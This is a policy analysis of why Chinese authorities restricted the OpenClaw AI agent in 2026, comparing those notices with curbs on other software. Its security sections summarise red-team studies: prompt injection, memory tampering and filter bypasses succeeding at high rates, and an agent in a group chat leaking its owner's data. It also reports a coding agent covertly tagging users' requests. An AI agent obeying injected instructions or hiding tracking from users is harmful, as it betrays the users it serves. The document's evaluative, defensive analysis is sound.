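*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 reports of flaws filed between 31 January and 15 April. Of these, 223 dated from before March. The lower Chinese numbers may include only flaws listed in a public catalogue.

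A large number of reports is not in itself proof of bad software. OpenClaw was famous, its code was public, and many researchers were looking for flaws at once. The kinds of flaws are more informative:

- The gateway accounted for 121 reports, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones.
- Another 119 concerned the connections to chat apps. These repeatedly came from one mistake, which was to identify a sender by details that could change on the chat platform.
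- The filter that decides which commands the agent may run accounted for 77. It recognised a command by its text, so an attacker could get a forbidden command through by writing it differently.
- The sandbox accounted for 39. OpenClaw did not enforce isolation itself, so the protection depended on how the user had set up other software.

Suwansathit and colleagues also found that an attacker could combine three flaws, each rated moderate or high, to run any command on the computer without logging in. An office that fixed only the flaws rated critical would still have been vulnerable to this attack.

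Only 11 of the 470 reports concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection takes place. Programmers can fix a faulty password check with an update, but there is no comparable repair for a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, so a count of software flaws largely leaves out prompt injection. Prompt injection could therefore be common despite the small number of reports.

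Updates protect against known flaws, but OpenClaw released new versions so often that updating was difficult. Zimubang (2026), in *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* ("The Father of the Lobster, Trapped in the Lobster"), counted 106 stable releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. The NVDB told offices both to use the latest version and to test the software thoroughly before deployment. A large organisation that spent a week testing each version would have stayed about three versions behind.

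### What the model provider sees

Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned users that the company supplying the language model can see any personal information or password that the agent reads. A malicious provider could also write its own tool requests to make the agent run harmful commands on the user's computer. The university therefore advised against using unknown providers and services that forward requests to someone else's model.

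CNCERT's four risks do not include documents reaching the provider of a cloud model, and neither the NVDB's list nor the industrial centre's alert explains this risk. The omission is surprising because this happens in ordinary use, without any attack or mistake. It may well be the strongest reason for a state office to restrict the agent. The authorities may have left it out because their advice was for the general public, who send text to AI companies every day, or because many of those companies are Chinese.

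A model running inside the office avoids this problem, but it can still obey a hidden instruction or delete the wrong folder.

### How often attacks succeed

Several research teams have attacked OpenClaw under controlled conditions. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested the same 205 attacks, in 13 categories, on OpenClaw and products derived from it, using different language models.

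With GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, 2 of the 11 attempts to gain initial access succeeded. No attack through add-ons worked, which is surprisingly good given the malicious skills on ClawHub, but the test used a fixed set of attacks and could not cover everything in a public marketplace. Attacks succeeded in more categories with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the same harness, so an office's choice of model affected its security.

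Tencent's QClaw did badly, with 55.1% of the attacks succeeding, so switching to it would not have solved an office's security problem.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* reviews a test on a live OpenClaw installation. Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against an agent that had not been tampered with. Tampering with the agent's capabilities (such as its skills), its identity, or its stored knowledge raised the success rate to between 64% and 74%. In another study, OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Hidden instructions and escapes from the sandbox were the hardest to stop.

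In the same review, some of the best models resisted a hidden instruction in a single message, but attacks that persisted over time succeeded against them 95.5% of the time. This matters for an office assistant because it may keep the same memory for months and read hundreds of outside documents in that period.

These percentages don't measure how likely a particular office is to suffer an attack. Researchers chose the attacks, often because they expected some to work, and newer models may resist them better. But the studies support the authorities' basic claim that OpenClaw's default settings gave weak protection in early 2026.

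### Incidents in China

Most public reports of harm in China are anecdotes. Liao and Chen repeated a developer's story about a friend who exposed his browser to the internet through a remote desktop while using OpenClaw to write code. A few days later, fraudulent charges nearly used up his credit card limit. The likely cause was the exposed remote desktop, which is a separate program from OpenClaw.

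智通財經 (2026), a financial news service, quoted a user who had put his agent in a group chat with over 3,000 people. He said that the group's members attacked the agent for two hours and that it revealed his private information. The story rests on his word, but it is plausible because OpenClaw's developers warn that anyone who can message a shared agent can direct it. NTD mentions similar complaints on Chinese social media about deleted files, leaked information and unintended transactions.

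In the best-documented Chinese case, the security company Qihoo 360 accidentally released a private encryption key in the installation package for its OpenClaw-based assistant, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026). A website uses such a key to prove its identity to browsers, so anyone who copied it could have impersonated the company's site or intercepted messages. The fault was Qihoo 360's, not OpenClaw's, but it undermines the assumption that a product from a Chinese security company must be safer than the original.

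Some databases make the evidence of harm look stronger than it is. OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* classifies the matter as a hazard rather than an incident and states that "no specific harm has yet been reported". Yet its AI-generated summary states that the agent "has caused multiple security incidents", including data leaks and fraud.

No breach at a state office is publicly known, but that is not very reassuring, because a Chinese agency would be unlikely to announce one. As far as outsiders can tell, the notices were a precaution. The authorities could point to real weaknesses and to damage elsewhere.

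### What version 2.0 changed

The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 at the end of August, almost six months after the notices. According to Zimubang, the developers worked hardest on security. In earlier versions, a user could easily paste a password into the conversation, where it would stay in the chat record. Now, when the agent needs a password or key, the user types it into a masked field, and it stays out of the record.

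The technology news site The Register found that other weaknesses remained. OpenClaw still did not turn on its sandbox automatically, and it stored passwords and keys unencrypted, so anyone who copied the files could read them. Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session without separating what each of them can reach through the network or in the file system.

The new memory functions in OpenClaw 2.0 may help attackers as well as users. The software reviews old conversations in the background, moves useful information into long-term memory and turns completed tasks into new skills. This process could preserve a hidden instruction from a single conversation. OpenClaw also records where each memory came from, which should help investigators find the source. It is too early to know whether this benefit outweighs the added risk.

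Version 2.0 is also much easier to install, so more people without technical knowledge can run it. In November, Perry still saw major security challenges (*OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, 2026).

### Prohibition or isolation

The argument for keeping OpenClaw off office computers is strongest for employees' ordinary work machines, where it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out (the "lethal trifecta"). Few employees could set up a sandbox or judge whether a skill is safe, and one mistake could expose colleagues' data too. A leak also can't be undone the way a deletion sometimes can, by restoring files from a backup.

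A ban is also easier to explain than safe use, which requires decisions about networks, permissions, passwords, add-ons and logs. In early March the program was a few months old and new flaws were appearing every day, so a security department had good reason to choose a ban.

Isolating the agent reduces the risk because most of the danger comes from what it can access. An agent on a separate computer, with its own accounts and only public documents, can do little harm even if an attacker controls it. According to Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, unintended actions, data leaks and unvetted components are risks with all AI agents, and OpenClaw amplifies them without creating a new kind. If so, banning only OpenClaw leaves an office exposed to the same risks from other agents. Employees who want an agent may also use one on a phone or cloud service that the office cannot monitor.

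Singapore took the second approach. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published by the country's cybersecurity agency on 28 May, acknowledges that agents offer "real productivity benefits". It advises organisations to:

- use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with broad access;
- give each agent its own short-lived credentials;
- send its outside connections through a checkpoint that can block and record them;
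- require human approval for payments, deletions and external messages, enforced by the system and not just by an instruction to the model;
- test before deployment that these controls really stop a forbidden action.

CSA Singapore recommends rebuilding the agent's whole environment, including its memory, from a clean copy after a break-in, because a restart could leave an attacker's instructions in place. This fits the finding that later attacks are much more likely to succeed once an agent's memory has been tampered with.

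The two approaches are more similar than they seem. CSA Singapore also tells organisations to avoid the open-source version on critical systems and on systems that handle sensitive data, which would rule out most computers in a ministry or a bank. China's guidelines of 22 March likewise recommend that people who want to use the program isolate it. The two mainly disagree about whether an office should offer its staff a safe place to run an agent and pay for the extra computers and expertise this requires.

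Keeping OpenClaw off ordinary office computers was reasonable on the evidence available in March. That evidence does not support banning all use by state bodies, since an isolated agent that prepares public information would avoid most of the risks in the advisories. It also gives little support for banning only OpenClaw. CSA Singapore advises organisations to check whether variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw meet their security requirements, and the test results for QClaw suggest that Chinese offices needed to do the same with domestic versions.

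## Why did Beijing restrict a tool that local governments were subsidising?

In the same week that state offices were telling staff not to install OpenClaw, several Chinese local governments proposed paying companies to use it. The two policies conflicted less than they seemed to, because the money was mainly for private companies and the main subsidy plans were still drafts. Later that year, national policy encouraged agents even in government and banking, so the notices were probably a precaution against unsupervised copies rather than a turn against agents in general.

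### The draft subsidies

The best-known offer came from Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei has its headquarters. According to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026), the district released ten draft measures on 7 March for OpenClaw developers and "one-person companies". In these companies, a single founder uses AI for work, such as programming and marketing, that would otherwise need employees.

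News reports gave different ceilings for the money. Yicai's *China's Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* mentioned 2 million yuan (about $290,000), other reports 4 million, and The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* 10 million. All three figures appear in the official text, the Longgang government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* ("Measures to Support OpenClaw and One-Person Companies, Draft for Comment"), but for different things:

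- **2 million yuan** was the most a company could receive for contributing important code, writing skills for local industries or connecting OpenClaw to robots and similar devices. It was also the yearly limit for companies that bought or built an OpenClaw system, with the district paying up to 40% of the cost.
- **4 million yuan** was the limit for a demonstration project that set an example for its industry, and for a year's support to the operator of a community of one-person companies.
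- **10 million yuan** was the limit for an equity investment, in which a fund buys a share of a company.

A company would have had to spend 5 million yuan on an OpenClaw system to receive the full 2 million. The 4 million yuan payments did not depend on using OpenClaw, and the 10 million was an investment, not a grant.

Xinhua's digest *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* ("Several Places Announce They Are 'Raising Lobsters'"), which Huanqiu carried on 11 March, covered Longgang's draft and three others, from Wuxi and Changshu in Jiangsu province, near Shanghai, and from Hefei, the capital of Anhui. Longhua, another Shenzhen district, released a draft on 10 March that covered AI agents in general, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

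| Local government | Examples of support | Highest amount | Status in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 40% of the cost of an OpenClaw system, up to 2 million yuan a year | 10 million yuan, as an equity investment | Draft; comments until 6 April |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | Up to 1 million yuan for cloud platforms that install OpenClaw for free | 5 million yuan, for technology such as robots and automated inspection | Draft |
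| Changshu | Up to 3 million yuan for platforms that offer free installation and training | 6 million yuan, for one-person companies chosen for talent programmes | Draft |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 15 measures for one-person companies and open-source AI projects, including OpenClaw | 10 million yuan | Draft |
| Longhua district, Shenzhen | Computing power, investment and recruitment for the agent industry | 20 million yuan, for key projects | Draft |

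Two of the drafts dealt with security. Wuxi would have required OpenClaw installations to be certified as compatible with domestic technology, presumably Chinese chips and operating systems. Cloud companies offering OpenClaw there would have had to limit its permissions, keep it out of folders with sensitive data and regularly have testers attack the system. Changshu planned to pay for security checks on skills. Longgang's ten measures set no security conditions for the software.

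### Government users in Shenzhen

Some local governments also adopted agents in their own offices, which is harder to reconcile with the notices. The main example is DinTal Claw, which Futian district launched for its civil servants. The agent checks applications to change health permits. According to China Daily, applicants used to wait up to a full working day for this check, but the agent reviews seven types of documents and gives staff an opinion within minutes. It also sorts complaints from the public and looks for their causes, which used to take staff up to a month.

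These figures are not independent. China Daily's article relies on a district official and on Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, which the district hired to develop its digital employees. Xiao also said that government departments across the country were asking for the company's product.

Unlike a copy that an employee installs independently, Futian's agent was commissioned by the district. It runs on the government's "external network", which Chinese offices use for unclassified administrative work. In the permit checks, staff receive the agent's assessment for reference. The agent may also be less closely connected to OpenClaw than the phrase "localised version" suggests, because Xiao said that the core architecture had been public since mid-January, before the name OpenClaw existed.

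The week before the notices became public, thousands of people attended an OpenClaw training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission, according to Reuters. This is evidence that officials encouraged people to use the software, but not that hospitals were using it. Longgang's draft went further by including government services among the fields in which an OpenClaw project could win up to 1 million yuan.

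### AI Plus and ambitious local officials

Reuters noted that local governments all presented their subsidy policies as carrying out AI Plus, Beijing's national plan to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for the adoption rate of agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Cities and districts then write their own plans for meeting such targets. A district that wants to show progress needs something visible to support, and in early March OpenClaw was as visible as anything in Chinese technology.

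Longgang's officials seem to have attached OpenClaw to an existing programme. Their draft cites a city plan for one-person companies, which took effect on 1 January. Under that plan, Shenzhen aims to have more than ten communities of such companies by the end of 2027, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem* (2026). Much of what Longgang offered, including two months' free housing, cheap offices and three months of free computing power, would have made sense without OpenClaw.

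This history supports the view that local officials moved faster than the central government. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly describes local governments as competing to show support for priority technologies. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thought adoption had outpaced the regulators.

However, MIIT had warned local officials about OpenClaw in its first alert, a month before Longgang's draft. The officials could reasonably have thought subsidies were still acceptable, because the alert had not told anyone to avoid the program. Wuxi's security conditions suggest its officials had taken at least some of the warnings seriously.

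The central government was also promoting AI. Eight central bodies, including MIIT, the internet regulator and SASAC, were behind MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan to promote AI in factories that appeared on the ministry's website on 7 January. These bodies were supposed to both spread AI and keep it safe, so some of the conflict lay within the central government. A digest by Xinhua, the state news agency, described Hefei's subsidy measures as "hardcore", a term of praise.

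### Separate rules for the state

Beijing may have wanted stricter rules for its own offices than for the private market, which was to receive most of the subsidies. An agent that leaks a start-up's files harms the start-up and its customers, while a leak from a ministry could expose unpublished policy or personal data about much of the population.

The mood in private companies was different. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Steinberger as telling Bloomberg that employees at many Chinese companies might lose their jobs for *not* using OpenClaw. He was probably exaggerating, and he had an interest in the program's popularity.

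A better distinction than state versus private use is whether the organisation chose the agent and controls what it can access, or an employee installed it alone. Dividing state from private use can't account for Futian's agent, the agents that state banks were building or Longgang's awards for government projects. Notices that required approval before use fit the better distinction exactly. The outright bans that some of Bloomberg's sources described fit it less well, unless the organisations intended to replace OpenClaw with something of their own, as two state banks later did.

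### Data security and loss of control

The simplest explanation is ordinary caution about data. Bloomberg's sources gave security as the reason, and OpenClaw had weaknesses that would worry any competent IT department. Authorities outside mainland China gave similar warnings, including Hong Kong's privacy commissioner on 16 March, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Data security also explains why state offices, which hold more sensitive documents, received stricter instructions than the public.

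Bloomberg also raised the possibility that officials feared losing control of a powerful technology. daily.dev's *OpenClaw fever grips China*, a summary of a report by the news site TechCentral, mentions a fear of "uncontrolled diffusion". Officials may have feared that agents would disobey their users, or that companies were spreading agents faster than the state could supervise them. The second is more plausible and is hard to separate from concern about data. None of the people who described the notices to reporters is known to have given either fear as the reason.

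The evidence that Beijing cared about who owned agent companies is firmer. In late April, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* presents this as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. That may be right, but the decision came about six weeks after the notices, and the sale of a company raises different questions from a clerk installing free software.

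The Council on Foreign Relations sees less of a contradiction. It describes a "coordinated regulatory apparatus" in which companies compete to spread agents, local governments help pay for them, and regulators respond quickly to the risks. This overstates how coordinated Chinese officials were in March. Chinese bodies published at least half a dozen separate warnings about OpenClaw between 10 and 22 March, and no central body is known to have told the districts publicly what to do about their subsidies. Reuters reported on 11 March that it was unclear whether the restrictions would affect the subsidies. The Council's description fits the period from May onwards much better.

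### Investors and customers

The falls in Tencent's and MiniMax's shares on 11 March were small compared with the gains from the OpenClaw craze, which lifted some Chinese technology shares by as much as 22%, according to daily.dev. Investors seem to have seen the notices as a limit on one group of customers, not the end of the business.

Other figures suggest that they were right, at least for a while. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that computer sales on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping site, rose 40% in March as people bought separate machines for their agents. Some of those sales must have come before the notices, but the official safety advice also recommended using a separate machine. In early April, the six AI models that processed the most text worldwide were all Chinese. Agents contribute heavily to such totals because they can use five to thirty times as much text per task as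 a chatbot.

### National rules for agents

Officials spent the spring working out how people could use agents safely. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, worked on standards, and on 17 April CNCERT issued another advisory on using OpenClaw securely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026).

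On 8 May, the internet regulator, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) issued the most important document, a set of national guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives their official aims as carrying out AI Plus and encouraging the "orderly growth" of agents. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that they cover security, technical standards and adoption by industry.

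The guidelines describe 19 areas in which organisations should use agents. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office lists e-government, the courts, energy, healthcare and banking among them. Several of these are areas where a leak would do the most damage and where the March notices had applied. Three central bodies were recommending agents for state offices two months after state offices had warned their staff about OpenClaw.

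The guidelines suggest that Beijing was cautious about data and that its rules arrived after the software did. By May, security departments had at least an outline of how supervised use should work, which they had lacked in March. The guidelines are hard to reconcile with a general fear of powerful agents, which should have led Beijing to keep them out of courts and power companies for longer. They also count against a permanent division between the state and the private market.

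The guidelines are not a law, however. Documents of this type tell officials what to promote and supervise but do not usually set penalties. China Policy notes that the cabinet's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster progress on AI legislation. As far as outsiders know, the guidelines did not cancel the notices, and an office could follow both by forbidding OpenClaw and buying an approved agent.

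### Local support after March

Longgang's draft left its starting date blank ("X month X day" of 2026), and the district is not known to have adopted it. The other four plans are not known to have taken effect either. Longgang has other AI subsidies in force that are easy to confuse with the draft. For example, the Longgang government's *2026年深圳市龙岗区场景应用揭榜项目扶持申报指南* (2026) ("Guide to Applying for Support for Application Projects") offers technology suppliers up to 3 million yuan, but for robot projects and under different measures.

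OpenClaw did get official support in at least one place, on a smaller scale. Qianhai, a special economic zone in Shenzhen, offers one-person companies up to three months' free use of a platform that includes OpenClaw deployment. The Qianhai authority's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* ("Supporting Measures for Qianhai's OPC Communities"), which sets out this offer, is undated but is not marked as a draft.

Longgang continued to support agents without naming OpenClaw. In June the district advertised a free seven-day course to teach 40 would-be founders to build agents on ByteDance's platform Coze. Luo (2026), in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训* ("Longgang Launches Free OPC Business Training"), reports that graduates who started a business in the district could get two months' free housing, the same period as in the March draft.

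In September Longgang launched its own agent for local companies. It answers questions about government policy, puts companies in touch with departments and helps them find business. Yan's *又一龙搭子投入使用* (2026), a report for Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes a district official as hoping that every company will have one. The district also gave away 100 billion tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, with a limit of 1 billion per company.

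The giveaway was small. A hundred companies taking the full allowance would exhaust it. The official valued 1 billion tokens at about 10,000 yuan, so the whole giveaway was worth around 1 million yuan. Under the March draft, one company could have received about twice that in a year for buying an OpenClaw system.

Other governments also moved from subsidising a particular program to subsidising the use of AI models. In August, Haizhu district in Guangzhou offered to pay up to half of what some companies spend on running or improving their models, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year (Chen, 2026, *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*). Chongqing adopted a plan on 31 July that repeats the national target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 (the Chongqing government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划*, "Chongqing's AI Development Plan for 2026–2030"). Shenzhen's programme for one-person companies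 was still growing in November, when a neighbourhood in Longhua opened a service centre to help them with registration, taxes, desks and computing power (Wang and Hong, 2026, *大岭社区OPC服务中心揭牌*, "Daling Community OPC Service Centre Opens").

Local officials and the central government agreed throughout that companies should be encouraged to use AI agents. Local officials had therefore gone further than Beijing mainly by naming OpenClaw, a new and insecure program, in their policies. Most of those policies are not known to have taken effect.

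The notices may have had little to do with OpenClaw's disappearance from local policy, because the public was losing interest too. By early April, some of the initial excitement had waned, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times. Capelouto attributes the decline mainly to how hard OpenClaw was to use and how much tokens cost. An official choosing a product to subsidise in September had good reasons to pick something else, regardless of the security advice. TechNode reported that Tencent made a similar choice that month when it stopped accepting new QClaw users and offered existing ones an incentive to move to WorkBuddy.

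Futian is not known to have withdrawn its agent, but there has been no public confirmation since March that civil servants still use it. If they do, the May guidelines have made their position easier, because e-government is now one of the uses that Beijing officially encourages.

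## How do the notices compare with other government curbs on foreign software?

The OpenClaw notices resemble several earlier Chinese instructions against foreign technology, which also reached the public through unnamed people. But this time, Chinese officials kept promoting versions of the software that an organisation had adapted and could supervise. This suggests that the agent's broad access worried them more than its foreign origin, although the text of the notices, which would settle the question, is not public.

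### Internal instructions in China

The closest precedent dates from September 2023, when The Wall Street Journal reported that central government agencies had told officials not to use iPhones and other foreign phones for work or bring them into the office. Superiors passed on the rule in chat groups and meetings. Bloomberg then reported that the restriction was spreading to state-owned companies. In December, it reported that agencies and state firms in at least eight provinces had told staff to carry Chinese-brand phones. Here too, the accounts came from unnamed people and no text became public.

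That time, however, the government responded. A week after the first report, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had issued no law, regulation or policy document against buying or using foreign phones. She also mentioned media reports of security incidents involving iPhones. An instruction given at a meeting is not a policy document, so her statement could be true even if the newspapers were right. Outsiders would have learned little from a similar denial about OpenClaw.

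In January 2026, two months before the OpenClaw notices, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli suppliers. The authorities were concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. One of the suppliers was Palo Alto Networks, which published its own warning about OpenClaw two weeks later. The reports did not identify which body issued the instruction. The suppliers sold different kinds of software, which suggests that the authorities chose them by home country.

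The Windows 10 case is more surprising because the Chinese state already had a good deal of control over the software. In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security told some state-linked organisations to uninstall a government edition, according to Stan's *China is ripping Windows 10 out of its state agencies* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter. The edition comes from a joint venture that Microsoft and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group set up in 2016. The Chinese side holds the majority stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *China reportedly orders state agencies to uninstall its government-only edition of Windows*. The joint venture removed the OneDrive storage service, kept updates and activation inside China, and let government users replace Microsoft's encryption with Chinese algorithms.

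The ministry still ordered an end to the product's use several months before February 2027, when the joint venture had already planned to retire it. Bloomberg's sources mentioned data security concerns but no particular flaw, and Microsoft said it knew of no security incident affecting the edition, which was still receiving regular updates. An undisclosed flaw could explain the hurry, but so could a wish to finish replacing foreign software sooner, which the planned retirement makes more plausible. Stan points out that the order came weeks before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a political motive.

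The anonymous sources named an issuer for Windows 10 but not for OpenClaw. They also described a clearer task for Windows 10, since an organisation either has the government edition installed or does not.

### The warning about Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can read a company's code, edit files and run commands, so it has much of the access that made OpenClaw risky. On 8 July 2026 the NVDB, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform, warned that some versions of Claude Code contained a security "backdoor", a hidden way for an outsider to obtain information or gain control.

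The facts behind this warning are unusually easy to check. Chen (2026), in *工信部首次定调：Claude Code危害严重* ("Industry Ministry Rules for the First Time That Claude Code Is Seriously Harmful"), describes what a Reddit user found on 30 June. Claude Code read the computer's time zone and checked whether the user was connecting through an address that contained the name of a Chinese cloud company, AI company or reseller. If it found a match, it slightly altered the characters of the date in the instructions it sent to Anthropic with each request. Anthropic could recognise this mark without the user seeing anything unusual.

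A member of the Claude Code team acknowledged the feature the next day. He described it as an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger protections and would remove the feature in the next day's release. The NVDB's list of affected versions runs from 2.1.91, released on 2 April, to 2.1.196, released on 29 June, which is consistent with his account. The NVDB's description was somewhat broader than the Reddit user's because it included identifying information as well as location.

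The NVDB told developers to uninstall these versions immediately or upgrade to one without the code. It also recommended tighter control over which development tools could make outside connections from important parts of a company's network. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that China had "told companies to drop" Claude Code, but it also mentions the option to upgrade. This exaggeration resembles the description of the mixed OpenClaw notices as a national ban.

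*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were not supposed to be using the product. This did not contradict the NVDB, since Anthropic had already confirmed the hidden code. But it does make the option to upgrade rather odd, because a Chinese regulator was telling people how to keep using a product that its maker did not allow them to have.

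Alibaba had acted before the regulator. On 3 July AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reported, citing one person familiar with the order, that the company had banned Claude Code at work, effective 10 July. According to Huxiu's *Claude Code安全漏洞加速国产AI编程工具替代进程，阿里Qoder等受益* (2026) ("Claude Code Flaw Speeds the Switch to Chinese AI Coding Tools"), Alibaba recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, instead. Security was probably not its only motive, since Alibaba sells Qoder and, as Constantin notes, Anthropic had accused it in June of trying to copy Anthropic's models.

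*Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) found that other Chinese technology companies were also adopting domestic coding tools, including ByteDance's Trae. These tools also need to read and change a company's code, so replacing Claude Code with one of them does little to reduce the general risks of using an agent. It does end the company's reliance on a foreign developer that had hidden a tracking feature from its users.

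### The American order against DeepSeek

The US ban on DeepSeek's products explicitly cites the company's origin. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying the Chinese company's products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length. Mullin described DeepSeek as a foreign company with servers in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure. He argued that employees' prompts could carry sensitive data to China and that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

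Some of these concerns would apply to almost any AI company. Johnson (2026) observes in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that every major model works by receiving prompts and that the privacy concerns could extend to American models too. The argument specific to DeepSeek depends on Chinese law and where the servers are.

The US order against DeepSeek has a clear legal basis, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A council reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. Homeland Security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the defence department for its own agencies, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. Readers of the DeepSeek order therefore know who issued it, under what power and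 for whom. It does not bind private companies or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), which adds that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on its own government computers in February 2025.

The American order, however, was also an internal instruction at first. The copy in the official gazette, the Federal Register, has a release date of 24 July, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, nearly three months later. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also dates the order to July, while Johnson gives 26 June. Agencies had 60 days from its issuance to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the order was published.

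Mullin told agencies to remove the products immediately or seek an exception, which required a "compelling justification" such as harm to an essential function. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, decides each request in writing. Some of the OpenClaw notices also required approval, but nobody has reported who gave it or on what grounds. Until removal was complete, Mullin encouraged agencies to watch their network traffic, keep better logs and flag unusual activity. His order was published, but it omits how many agencies had DeepSeek installed.

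Chinese officials objected to the U.S. ban on DeepSeek in government systems. Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory and described national security as a pretext. These objections are less persuasive because two months earlier, China's own security ministry had reportedly ordered an American product off state computers without naming a flaw in it.

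### The cases side by side

The two tables include what unnamed people told reporters. For the iPhone, security software, OpenClaw and Windows 10 cases, no outsider is known to have published the instruction itself.

| Case | Issuer | Internal or published | Who had to comply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones, 2023 | Not named | Internal | Staff at central agencies, then at some local agencies and state firms | None reported |
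| Foreign security software, January 2026 | Not named | Internal | An unknown number of companies in China | Unclear |
| OpenClaw, March 2026 | Not named | Internal | Some agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks | None reported |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | NVDB | Published | Nobody was bound; advice to developers with affected versions | Immediately |
| Windows 10, August 2026 | Ministry of State Security | Internal | Some state-linked organisations | Months before the planned end in February 2027 |
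| DeepSeek, July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Internal, then published in October | Federal civilian agencies | Immediately, or request an exception within 60 days |

| Case | Stated reason | Domestic replacement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | None published | Chinese phones | Foreign ministry denied that any formal document existed |
| Foreign security software | Confidential data could go abroad | None named | No official confirmation known |
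| OpenClaw | Security | None named; two state banks announced their own agents | Regulators did not immediately answer reporters |
| Claude Code | Hidden code that sent data without consent | None named by the NVDB; Alibaba chose Qoder | Anthropic said users in China were never authorised |
| Windows 10 | Data security, without details | None named; Chinese operating systems are available | Microsoft knew of no security incident |
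| DeepSeek | Chinese law, data transfer and possible flaws | None named | China called the ban discriminatory |

It is therefore normal for Chinese workplace restrictions to be given as internal instructions with no named issuer. We can infer little from this secrecy about why officials acted against OpenClaw in particular, because they would have been equally secretive whether they were worried about foreigners or about software that deletes e-mail.

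### Foreign origin or broad access?

Foreign origin has been enough to get a product restricted before. State offices or companies reportedly had to give up iPhones, foreign firewalls and foreign operating systems, none of which are agents. OpenClaw could have been restricted for the same reason. Its author had just joined OpenAI, and China Daily mistakenly reported that OpenAI had acquired the program. An official who believed that report had a reason to distrust OpenClaw however it was configured.

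But a foreign developer has less control over open-source software than over proprietary software. Microsoft controls the source code of Windows and can stop supporting it, whereas a Chinese company can change OpenClaw's code and run its own version without asking anyone. Beijing has long accepted this arrangement for operating systems, since the Chinese competitors to Windows are mostly built on Linux, which a Finnish student started.

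The data also follow a different path, since an office that connected OpenClaw to a Chinese model and gave it orders through a Chinese messenger did not need to send its documents abroad, and Steinberger would have received nothing. Concern about foreign access would justify a rule against American models, or against add-ons that contact foreign servers, but it does not explain a rule against OpenClaw itself. Officials might still have feared a hidden function in the code. They could look for one, though the frequent releases would have made this a lot of work.

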